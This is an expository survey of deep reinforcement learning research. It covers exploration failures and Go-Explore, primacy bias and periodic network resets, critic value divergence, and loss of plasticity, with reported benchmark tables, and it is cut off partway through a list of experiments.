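Suppose an agent has learned a route of 100 precise moves, each a choice between two actions, and a wrong move ends the episode. The same rule holds on the next five squares, which the network has never seen, and it prefers the wrong action on three of them. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes its non-preferred action 5% of the time. It finishes the known route in about 0.6% of episodes (0.95¹⁰⁰) and passes all five new squares about once in 1.5 million episodes. With ε = 0.01, it finishes the known route 61% of the time but rarely departs from its wrong preferences, so it passes the new squares about once in 13 million episodes. The best constant ε, about 0.06, gives one success in 825,000 episodes. If the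 agent could walk the known route without noise and then act at random, it would succeed once in 32 episodes.

Reducing the noise gradually during training doesn't let the agent both reach the end of the route and explore well from there. While the noise is high, the agent can't reach the end, and once the noise is low enough for it to get there, it explores little. A stochastic policy can't be relied on to be confident on familiar squares and undecided on new ones, because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike any they were trained on. An entropy bonus doesn't help, because it spreads out the action probabilities equally along the whole route.

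In derailment, the early policy reaches a distant state by luck but doesn't learn to return to it. An on-policy learner uses the trajectory for an update and discards it, and the same noise that led to the discovery then prevents the repeated successes needed to learn the route. More training at the same noise level mostly produces more failed attempts. Derailment depends less on the seed than detachment does. In Agarwal and colleagues' task, the novelty-seeking runs split roughly in half, whereas derailed runs can all fail in the same way.

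Some evidence of this comes from a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only for putting the object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and PPO with a count-based novelty reward found none in two billion. Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of the novelty-seeking runs. All of them discovered how to touch the object and get both grippers around it. But in 18 runs the agent had grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it had touched it, although the rarely visited grasping states gave some of the highest novelty rewards. Of the other two runs, one never discovered lifting and the other rarely repeated it. The agents evidently had difficulty returning to what they had found. This is consistent with derailment, but the counts alone don't establish that random actions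 were the cause, since grasping might also be hard for the network to learn.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed an algorithm, Go-Explore, to remove both failures, so its results also test their diagnosis. It begins with an exploration phase that keeps an *archive* of states the agent has reached, together with the best route to each. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a state from the archive, with a preference for those it has seldom explored from.
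2. It returns to that state without exploring. In an Atari game this means loading a saved copy of the simulator, so nothing can go wrong on the way.
3. It explores from there by taking 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in a consistent direction.
4. It adds any new kind of state to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found one that scores higher or gets there in fewer steps.

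There are too many distinct screens to store, so the archive groups similar ones into *cells*. The 2019 version shrank each frame to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and frames that came out identical shared a cell. The 2021 version adjusts the resolution automatically during the run.

The exploration phase uses no neural network and outputs a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything in the game varies. A second phase therefore trains a network with PPO, starting it near the end of a recorded route and moving the start back towards the beginning as it succeeds. Both this phase and the final tests used *sticky actions*, where the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

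The 2021 paper reports these average scores:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, automatic cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells | over 1.7 million | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, returning by policy, hand-made cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |

These were records at the time, but only among methods tested with sticky actions. Go-Explore processed about 30 billion frames per game, similar to the number used by the large agents it was compared with. On the robot arm, its exploration phase found a way to fill each of the four shelves, and the second phase turned the recorded routes into reliable policies in 99% of runs.

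Go-Explore comes close to testing the data route, because it supplies the missing experience. Random actions from well-chosen starting points produced trajectories that earlier agents had not found in billions of frames of training, and an ordinary network then learned to play from them. So the shortage of informative episodes was a large part of the problem. But the network was new, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that had already trained for billions of frames without success could have learned from the same trajectories.

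Learning from a single recorded route was also unreliable. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues trained on one route through the first level of Montezuma's Revenge and succeeded in only 40% of attempts. When they trained on ten routes from different runs, all five attempts succeeded.

### Saved simulators and hand-made cells

An obvious objection is that Go-Explore could load saved states, while its competitors had to play every game from the start. Uber's original announcement, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, claimed average scores above 400,000 and set off a debate about whether such resets were legitimate. The 2019 paper argues that most robots train in simulators anyway, so a designer who only needs a reliable final policy has no reason to avoid resets. That is reasonable for robots with good simulators, but it leaves out agents that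 have to learn in the real world.

Loading saved states can also mislead the search. In an example from the same paper, a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a bridge some distance away. By saving its progress after each lucky step, the robot will eventually find a way straight through the traffic. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. But no policy can follow it reliably, because the traffic is different every time.

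The version in the last row of the table doesn't use saved states. It trains a policy to return to a chosen cell by following the stored route cell by cell, and adds randomness to the policy only when the agent is slow to reach the next one. It uses sticky actions throughout training. Its scores are still far above those of earlier algorithms, so loading saved states doesn't explain all of the gain. Exploring with the policy also found over four times as many cells as taking random actions. This advantage was absent at the start of training and grew as the policy acquired skills that it could reuse in new rooms.

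But this version used hand-made cells, which raise another objection. For Montezuma's Revenge, a designer chose to define cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held. This kind of information made a large difference on Pitfall in 2019, where the method reached 22 rooms and earned no reward with automatic cells, but reached all 255 rooms with cells based on room and position and, after the second phase, scored 59,494 on average. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to screens that look nearly the same but call for different actions. The 2021 paper has results without saved states and results without hand-made cells, but none with both removed, so it is unclear how well the method would do in an unfamiliar environment that an agent can't rewind.

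### Whether detachment was the cause

The hand-made cells alone can't explain Go-Explore's gains. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a count-based novelty agent that used the same cells in Montezuma's Revenge and scored 12,240, while Go-Explore scored more than 1.7 million. The novelty-seeking agent that controlled the robot arm also used the same cells as Go-Explore, and it failed.

These comparisons show that remembering and returning helped, but they don't separate detachment from derailment. Go-Explore both stores its frontier and returns to it without noise, and either change could account for most of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require one agent with an archive and noisy returns, and another with noise-free returns and no archive. The robot-arm data suggest derailment more than detachment, since the agents kept touching the object but seldom managed the next step. Agarwal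 and colleagues' two-chain environment provides better evidence that agents lose track of a whole region, but they designed it to bring out the problem.

Agent57, a rival algorithm from the same period, complicates the diagnosis. Instead of keeping an archive of states to return to, it uses novelty rewards, one kind of which resets every episode, and learns how best to balance novelty and score. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall, well above Go-Explore's 6,954 with automatic cells, and 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge, well below Go-Explore's 43,791. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Agent57 trained for 100 billion frames without sticky actions. Still, its Pitfall result suggests that a novelty reward the agent can't permanently use up partly prevents the loss of promising states.

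### Archives for language-model agents

Researchers have since adapted the same cycle to agents built on language models. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes several related methods, which all keep an archive of states and differ mainly in how they pick a state and explore from it. Go-Explore picks a state at random or by visit counts, then acts at random. IGE has a language model choose the most promising state and explore from it. GLoW, the method the paper introduces, has the model judge each state against a summary of everything learned so far. It then explores several times from the chosen state, revising a second, local summary after each attempt.

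A language model can recognise a locked door or an unread letter as worth returning to, which visit counts can't. But if a language model chooses which states to revisit and consistently rates one as unimportant, the agent may never go back to it, even though it is still in the archive. The 2019 version of Go-Explore avoided this risk by giving every stored cell some probability of selection, however unpromising it looked.

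## Overfitting to early experience, and resetting the network

Go-Explore found trajectories that earlier agents had missed, and a new network learned to play from them. But Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network that has already trained for a long time sometimes can't learn from good data, even when the agent gathered the data itself. They called this the primacy bias, after people's tendency to generalise from the first few facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones.

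Agents with a replay buffer are prone to this because they train on old transitions more often than on new ones. Suppose an agent stores every transition and draws its batches uniformly. If it makes r updates per environment step (its *replay ratio*) with batches of b transitions, then by step T it has trained on the transition from step k about

$$r\,b\,\ln\frac{T}{k}$$

times. After a million steps, it has used a transition from step 1,000 ten times as often as one from step 500,000. Designers raise the replay ratio to learn more from each step, which matters when steps are expensive, as they are on a physical robot. A high ratio also means that the network makes many updates while the buffer is still nearly empty.

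### Heavy priming

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case of this, using soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. SAC trains a *critic*, which estimates action values, and an *actor*, the policy, which learns to choose the actions with the highest estimated values. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then switched to ordinary training at one update per step. Almost a million transitions later, it had still not recovered. Penalising large weights, a standard defence against overfitting, didn't help at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

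Agents aren't normally trained this way. The result also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the network and how much from the data, because a heavily primed agent behaves badly and so gathers poor data.

### What the failing agent had already gathered

The second experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the network. An SAC agent that made nine updates per step, a realistic setting, did poorly on the same robot. Nikishin and colleagues then restarted the same algorithm with new random weights and the failed agent's replay buffer. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the maximum for the task.

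The failed agent's data were therefore good enough to learn from, although they may not have been enough by themselves, since the new agent also gathered its own data, which the tandem experiments showed to be very important. The failed agent had the same buffer and could also keep gathering data, but its network could not use them. The high replay ratio was not always harmful, since the new agent could learn with it once it had a full buffer to train on.

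A third piece of evidence comes from a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets a reward only when it succeeds. The agent used DrQ, an algorithm that learns from camera images, and in one run its return stayed near zero. Nikishin and colleagues found that about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer had reached the goal. The agent had found the reward, but its critic had apparently settled on a useless solution in which its bootstrapped estimates mostly agreed with one another. With resets, DrQ learned a near-optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues picked this run as an example, but they report that such failures were frequent.

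The problem therefore starts in the network, but it then affects the data. An agent that could learn from the 2% of successful trajectories would soon have produced more of them. The stuck agent kept adding failures to its buffer, which made successes rarer in its batches and recovery harder.

### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues address this overfitting by replacing some or all of the network's weights with new random ones at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Training then continues without any preparation of the new weights. They tried this on SAC, on DrQ, and on SPR, a Q-learning agent for Atari that also learns to predict its own future internal representations.

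| Algorithm | Tasks | What they reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | all networks | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks, from images | last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play, and is scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The control tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and machines, where the highest possible return is 1,000. Each figure is the method's best result over several replay ratios and other settings.

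The plain average on Atari rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of the increase came from a single game, Up N Down, where the score rose from 8,873 to 60,185. Resets raised the score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in the other eight. In Pong, the average result fell from a narrow win to a clear loss.

The benefit depends heavily on the replay ratio, as the scores for SAC show.

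| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At 32 updates per step, resets more than double the score, but that replay ratio is far too high for an agent without resets. That agent does best at a ratio of 1, where it scores 500, so the practical gain from resets is about 30%. At one update per step, resets seem to lower the score, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

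The return drops sharply after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the buffer still holds everything the agent has seen. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch each time. A reset therefore removes the effect of early updates on the weights, but the agent still trains on the data its early policy collected.

How much of the network to reset depends on how hard its internal features are to learn. Resetting all of SPR's network clearly hurt it, probably because learning to interpret the Atari screen takes a long time. SAC receives positions and speeds directly, so its whole network can be reset. One reset was enough in some tasks, but in others the agent did best when resets continued throughout training. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run.

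Resetting the network to its original starting weights worked about as well as resetting it to new random ones, so the problem wasn't an unlucky initialisation. Ordinary regularisation wasn't a substitute for resets. A penalty on large weights lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it to 219.

### More updates, more resets

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) used resets to train agents with about ten times the usual number of updates, and greatly improved the agents' scores on both benchmarks. They argue that a network loses some of its ability to learn and generalise with every update, and that at a high replay ratio it uses up this ability before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore schedule resets by the number of updates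 instead of environment steps.

The software library nnabla-rl includes a reimplementation of their version of SAC that resets the network every 2.56 million updates by default. At 32 updates per step, that is once every 80,000 steps. At one update per step, a million-step run ends before the first reset, so it avoids the loss in the first row of the table above.

At its extreme, this approach is close to training on a fixed dataset, because an agent that makes 100 updates between steps learns mostly from old data. In a thread about the paper, D'Oro (2023) reports that the agent can make some updates without collecting new data, but not too many, and that even a tiny amount of fresh experience matters. He compares this with the tandem result.

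Resets also helped an Atari agent, BBF, to reach human-level scores from two hours of play. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) built BBF on D'Oro and colleagues' version of SPR, with a much larger network and eight updates per step. BBF resets every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 steps of play. Each reset moves the weights of its image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random values, which worked better than the earlier agent's 20%. After each reset, BBF learns from the rewards of the next ten steps plus its own estimate of the rewards after that. The number of steps then shrinks to three, so the new weights learn fast at first and more accurately later. Schwarzer and colleagues found that resets were clearly important to the result.

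They also ran the agents for a million steps, ten times the benchmark's limit, at two updates per step. BBF stayed ahead, but by the end D'Oro and colleagues' version of SPR had lost its advantage over plain SPR. The resets in D'Oro and colleagues' agent seem to have sped up early learning without improving the final agent, at least at that low ratio of updates to steps.

### Resetting without the drop

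A temporary collapse in performance after every reset does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine it could be dangerous. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) deals with this by keeping several networks and resetting one at a time. Each network proposes an action, and the agent chooses among them using the critic that has gone longest without a reset. A newly reset network can still influence what the agent does.

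*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids the drop in performance after a reset by using two networks with a shared replay buffer. One acts in the environment while the other only trains. At regular intervals, the algorithm resets the acting network and the other one takes over, so a network never acts until it has trained for a full interval. Maheshwari et al. tested this with SAC on four control tasks and averaged the return over the whole run, so that drops would lower a method's score.

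| Average return over a million steps | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with standard resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble, one reset at a time | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

The advantage doesn't come from having more weights, since two half-sized networks did about as well.

AltNet's waiting network learns from another network's behaviour, as the passive agents did in the tandem experiments. Those agents mostly played badly, but AltNet's waiting networks played well when they took over. This may be because the shared buffer holds data from many successive policies, including some from the waiting network's predecessors. Cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 noticeably lowered the return.

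Purely on-policy agents have no replay buffer to relearn from, so a full reset discards everything they have learned. Maheshwari and colleagues showed this with PPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, in runs of 10 million steps. Plain PPO reached a moderate return and then declined. With standard resets, its return collapsed after each reset. AltNet reached almost twice the return of plain PPO and held it, because the waiting network trained on the same fresh trajectories as the acting one. An older method trains the replacement network to imitate the old one before the switch. Both methods transfer knowledge through another network instead of stored data. The PPO result is less certain than the SAC results because it comes from a single environment.

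### Value divergence

Nikishin and colleagues defined the primacy bias broadly and attributed it to several causes. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) looked for a specific cause by repeating the priming experiment on an easier task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their SAC agent collected 1,000 random transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. Agents with more priming generally took longer to start learning, but many runs recovered. The easier task and larger starting dataset may explain why these runs recovered when those of Nikishin and colleagues did not.

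During priming, the critic's estimates rose to absurd heights, even for the transitions it was training on. Hussing and colleagues think it happens like this:

1. The critic overestimates some action that the data don't contain.
2. The actor, which learns to please the critic, shifts towards that action.
3. The target for a recorded transition includes the critic's estimate for the actor's next action, so the critic raises its estimates for recorded actions too.
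4. Adam, the usual optimiser, carries momentum from one update to the next, which speeds up the rise.

Adding a penalty that kept the actor close to recorded actions made the estimates rise much less, though they still rose somewhat. An agent normally corrects an overestimate by acting on it, as in Kumar and colleagues' bandit. But a primed agent makes all its updates without acting, and an agent with a replay ratio of 32 gets only one new transition for every 32 updates.

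Simple arithmetic shows why the inflated estimates last. SAC takes the bootstrapped part of its targets from a copy of the critic, which moves a fraction τ of the way towards the critic at each update. Suppose every estimate is too high by the same amount and the critic fits its targets exactly. Each update then multiplies the error in the copy by

$$1-\tau(1-\gamma).$$

With the common settings τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the overestimate by 0.99995, so it takes about 138,000 updates to fall to a thousandth of its size. In a task where a simulated two-legged body has to stand, Nikishin and colleagues found that DrQ's inflated values had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. A reset removes the inflated values immediately.

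Hussing and colleagues' own remedy leaves the weights alone. They divide the vector of features that feeds the critic's last layer by its length,

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

so that only the last layer can make the estimates large. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change started learning at once and its estimates had the right size. On 15 control tasks, it did about as well with eight updates per step and no resets as standard SAC did with 32 updates and resets.

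These results make "primacy bias" a doubtful name for much of what it covers. An overfitted network predicts its training data too well, but these critics predicted theirs badly. The problem also wasn't limited to early training, since the values diverged at arbitrary times in five runs on a simulated humanoid at 32 updates per step. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends on how much of the environment the data cover. Early data usually cover the least, which would explain why the damage so often starts then. Maheshwari and colleagues also saw a problem later in training. AltNet's performance declined when they stopped its resets after 400,000 steps, even though it had done most of its learning by then.

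Divergence isn't the whole explanation, though. At 32 updates per step, Hussing and colleagues' agent still improved when they reset the actor, and improved further when they reset the critic as well. In one hopping task, standard SAC with resets beat their agent until they gave it a single critic. SAC normally keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which had apparently made the agent too pessimistic. (Units that stop responding and other kinds of internal damage may account for some of the rest.)

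Whether a network memorises its first episodes or its critic's values diverge affects how much the content of those episodes matters. If the network had memorised them, its later behaviour might reflect what happened in them. A critic whose values have diverged has mostly lost the ability to tell good actions from bad ones, so the agent may fail in much the same way whatever its first episodes contained. The priming experiments show lasting damage from early training, but they don't show an agent keeping a particular early habit.

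### Agents that don't need resets, and agents that resets don't help

Several later designs work without resets or need them less. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network architecture that let SAC improve steadily without resets as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, although resets improved it further. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), the agent CrossQ with normalised weights remains reliable without resets at up to five updates per step.

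High replay ratios are also less necessary than they once seemed. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), an agent with five million parameters and one update per step beat a version with one million parameters and 15 updates per step, and trained five times as fast. However, *SimBa* reports that the larger agent learned nothing useful without resets at any replay ratio tested. On Atari 100k, *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) reports that an agent based on BBF scored 1.088 with two updates per step, while BBF itself scored 1.045 with eight.

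Resets can also do harm. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that the effect of resetting parameters varied between environments, and suggests that a reset can permanently lower performance by destroying useful structure in the network. Resetting only part of the network doesn't always prevent harm. *PRIME* (2026), a method for drones that provide emergency communications, resets only neurons that have become inactive, and its return varied by less than 2% across a range of reset intervals. A variant that chose neurons less selectively performed worse the more often it reset them.

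Resets don't help on some tasks because the agent never collects experience worth relearning from. In a small four-room maze where the agent has to reach a goal, the 2023 ensemble method succeeded, but the plain agent and the agent with standard resets failed. Hussing and colleagues similarly found that SAC with resets did no better than a random policy on a group of control tasks in which a simulated dog has to learn to move.

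They conclude that a reset helps only if the policy has already earned some reward. Their results don't fully fit this, because resets also helped on some humanoid tasks where the agent had seen very little reward. On the dog tasks, the critic's divergence apparently kept the agent from ever behaving well, so a problem that began in the network also left little useful data in the buffer. With normalised features, the agent learned these tasks well at one update per step. With eight updates per step and resets added, it matched TD-MPC2, a strong agent that plans with a learned model of its environment.

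## Losing the ability to learn

Resets improved some of Hussing and colleagues' agents even without value divergence, so the old networks must have had other faults. Researchers call the general problem *loss of plasticity*, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn from new data or new targets. A reset deals with this by discarding the network. Milder remedies require knowing what has gone wrong inside the network, and most proposed explanations have counter-examples.

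### Measuring plasticity

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised network. The comparison accounts for the difficulty of the task because both networks train on the same one. The loss need not be permanent, because a network can drift into a region where learning is slow and later leave it.

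To measure plasticity, researchers copy the network partway through training, give the copy a new task, and record how much of its error it removes in a fixed number of updates:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, divide the reduction in error by the starting error. Otherwise, a network near the end of its training would look untrainable because it has little error left to remove.

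A test of how well a network can still learn a new task has to be equally hard at every stage of training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) creates the targets by adding a random number between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current outputs, so every network starts with about the same error. An earlier version of the test took its targets from a randomly initialised network, which made the starting error depend on what the trained network had already learned.

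These tests show whether a network can still fit new targets. Some researchers also use "plasticity" for the ability to do well on unseen data, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) treats the two abilities as separate aspects of plasticity. In 2020, Ash and Adams found that networks starting from pre-trained weights learn faster than newly initialised ones but generalise worse, so a network can pass a test of fitting even when earlier training has harmed its performance on unseen data.

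### Many tasks in a row

The clearest evidence comes from supervised learning, where the network's mistakes don't affect its data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned from 1,200 images to tell two kinds of object apart, and the researchers tested it on 200 others. The pairs changed between tasks but didn't get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, after about six million updates, they did at best slightly better than a network with no hidden layers. This decline occurred at every step size shown, in results averaged over 30 runs.

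In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues started with five image classes and added five more at a time, up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At each stage, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network did better at first because its earlier learning helped. It fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

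Dohare and colleagues also tested PPO on a simulated ant that earns reward for moving forward efficiently. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, and PPO performed well until the first change, then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, PPO's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode and most of the network's units were inactive. They acknowledge that these results can't be as definitive as those from supervised learning, because in reinforcement learning an agent's ability to learn is hard to separate from its ability to generate informative data.

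Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets individual units instead of whole networks. For each unit, it keeps a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At every update, it gives new random incoming weights to the tiny fraction of units with the lowest averages. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't alter what the network has learned. It also protects new units from replacement for a while. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it also let the ant keep improving for all 50 million steps.

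### Proposed causes

A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every example, the unit is *dead*. No gradient reaches its incoming weights, so they stay the same unless changes in earlier layers make the unit's input positive for some examples.

Lyle and colleagues saw units die when a task changed abruptly. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then reshuffled the labels. While the network unlearned its old, confident answers, the gradients were large and tended to push a unit's input up or down for all images at once. Many units died, though some recovered once the network began to fit the new labels. Other units ended up with positive inputs for every image, so they just copied their input. Such units still learn, but a network with too many of them can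 represent little more than a linear function.

Dead units can't be the whole explanation, because networks also lose plasticity when they use leaky ReLUs, which always let some gradient through.

Growing weights may also make a network lose its ability to learn. In the ant experiments, the average size of PPO's weights rose steadily. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites the suggestion that the optimiser Adam makes large weights hard to change, because it limits how far a weight can move in one update. If that limit is 0.001, changing a weight by a tenth takes at least 10 updates for a weight of 0.1 and at least 1,000 for a weight of 10.

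*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found counter-examples to the idea that weight size, or any of several other measures, explains loss of plasticity. Networks with larger weights were sometimes more plastic and sometimes less, depending on the observations in the tasks. Lyle and colleagues later explained how weight growth can do harm even though weight size is not consistently correlated with plasticity. If all of a network's units die, no gradient reaches the weights and they stop growing, so the most badly damaged networks need not have the largest weights.

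A third measure is *feature rank*. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and their rank is roughly the number of independent ways they vary across inputs. The rank fell sharply in the failing ant. But Wang and colleagues proved that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. In their example, 100 inputs have features of rank 98, but two of the inputs have identical features. The task is to output 1 for one of these two, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The last layer's weights are all zero, so no gradient reaches the earlier layer, and the features can't change. Gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate, however long it runs. With a suitable learning rate, a sufficiently wide random network removes nearly all the error in a single update. Wang and colleagues designed the example to isolate this failure and don't claim that ordinary training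 produces it.

Other explanations concern the shape of the loss surface. *Sharpness* is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a loss of ½λw², the sharpness is λ, and a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so a learning rate that was safe early in training can become unstable as the surface sharpens. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) shows that shrinking updates, inactive units and falling feature rank don't explain plasticity loss in all the settings it considers. It proposes instead that networks lose plasticity because the loss surface becomes flat in more and more directions. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the number of curved directions also fails to explain plasticity by itself.

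Researchers tested how well several measures predict plasticity. They trained small networks on hundreds of tasks in a row and saved copies along the way. They then used each measure to predict which of two copies would learn a new task better over 100 updates, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Correct guesses, slowly changing regression | Correct guesses, digits with shuffled pixels |
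|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |
| Feature rank | 70% | 87% |
| Number of curved directions in the loss | 75% | 72% |
| Strength and reliability of the gradient | 98% | 90% |

The last measure, Wang and colleagues' own, combines the size of the gradient on the new task with its consistency between batches. It predicts learning well but doesn't explain why the gradient has become weak. All the tests used supervised learning, and the regression networks had only two hidden layers of five units each.

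### Several causes at once

Lyle and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one does not fix the others. Earlier studies had mostly missed one cause, the size of the targets. The team trained networks to predict random numbers plus a constant, then gave them a new set of random numbers to predict. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks learned the second, even though the data had not changed during the first task.

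Value-based agents routinely have to predict large values, which can make a network lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99 has to predict a value of 100. Lyle and colleagues had the network assign probabilities to a grid of possible values, so that it never has to output a large number. In a simple task with that discount factor, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely. Hussing and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the critic diverges as its own errors make its targets grow.

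Lyle and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy for classifiers was to combine layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer's units to a standard mean and spread, with a penalty on large weights. Dohare and colleagues had reported that normalisation made plasticity loss worse. Weight growth partly explains the disagreement, because without the penalty, Lyle and colleagues' normalised networks also got worse at new tasks as their weights grew. In reinforcement learning, the penalty interfered with their Atari agents, but layer normalisation alone gave those agents a modest gain and helped SAC on almost all the control tasks tested.

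Abrupt changes do much more damage than gradual ones. Lyle and colleagues re-randomised between 1% and 100% of a dataset's labels at a time, while keeping the total number of changed labels the same. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but changing 10% did much more. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* also finds less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually, and suggests blending successive tasks as a remedy. A reinforcement learning agent's data often change gradually with its policy, so experiments with sudden changes may overstate the damage in ordinary training. However, the ant that collapsed under constant friction did so without any sudden change.

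### Shrinking action noise in PPO

Explanations that involve old data don't apply to that collapse, because PPO has no replay buffer. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Juliani and Ash pointed out that the current experience PPO learns from may lack information the agent needs. They considered earlier demonstrations of plasticity loss in on-policy agents somewhat ad hoc, and studied it across several environments and kinds of change. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla and colleagues linked the collapse of PPO's internal features to a breakdown of its limit on policy changes.

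Juliani and Ash studied only tasks with a fixed list of actions. Robots have to choose quantities, such as the force at each joint, and PPO usually draws these from a bell curve. The network outputs the mean μ for each state, and a separate learned number σ, the standard deviation, sets how much the actions vary around μ. If actions near the mean earn more than those further away, the updates reduce σ.

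Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small σ also makes the network harder to train. The log-probability of an action a depends on the mean through

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{terms without } \mu.$$

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of an action a has slope (a − μ)/σ² with respect to μ. Sampled actions typically lie about σ from the mean, so the slope is about 1/σ in size. The curvature has size 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the slope typically grows about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold. Moving the mean by 0.1 hardly changes the policy when σ is 1, but shifts it by a full standard deviation when σ is 0.1.

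Grieco and colleagues proved that in PPO, under certain conditions on the averages involved, the expected gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the expected sharpness at least as fast as 1/σ². They checked this on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training, which changed σ suddenly without changing the network's weights. The fitted exponents of 1/σ were slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the sharpness. They know of no efficient way to estimate the constants that the sharpness theorem assumes, so its conditions remain untested.

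They then repeated Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment with changing friction and recorded σ, which the original paper had not reported. Reward collapsed when σ collapsed, and the remedies that worked best were also the ones that kept σ highest. Two further experiments tested whether σ was the cause:

- *Copying σ.* Standard PPO, with no penalty on its weights, had to use the values of σ that the agents with a weight penalty had produced during their training. Its reward was then comparable to theirs.
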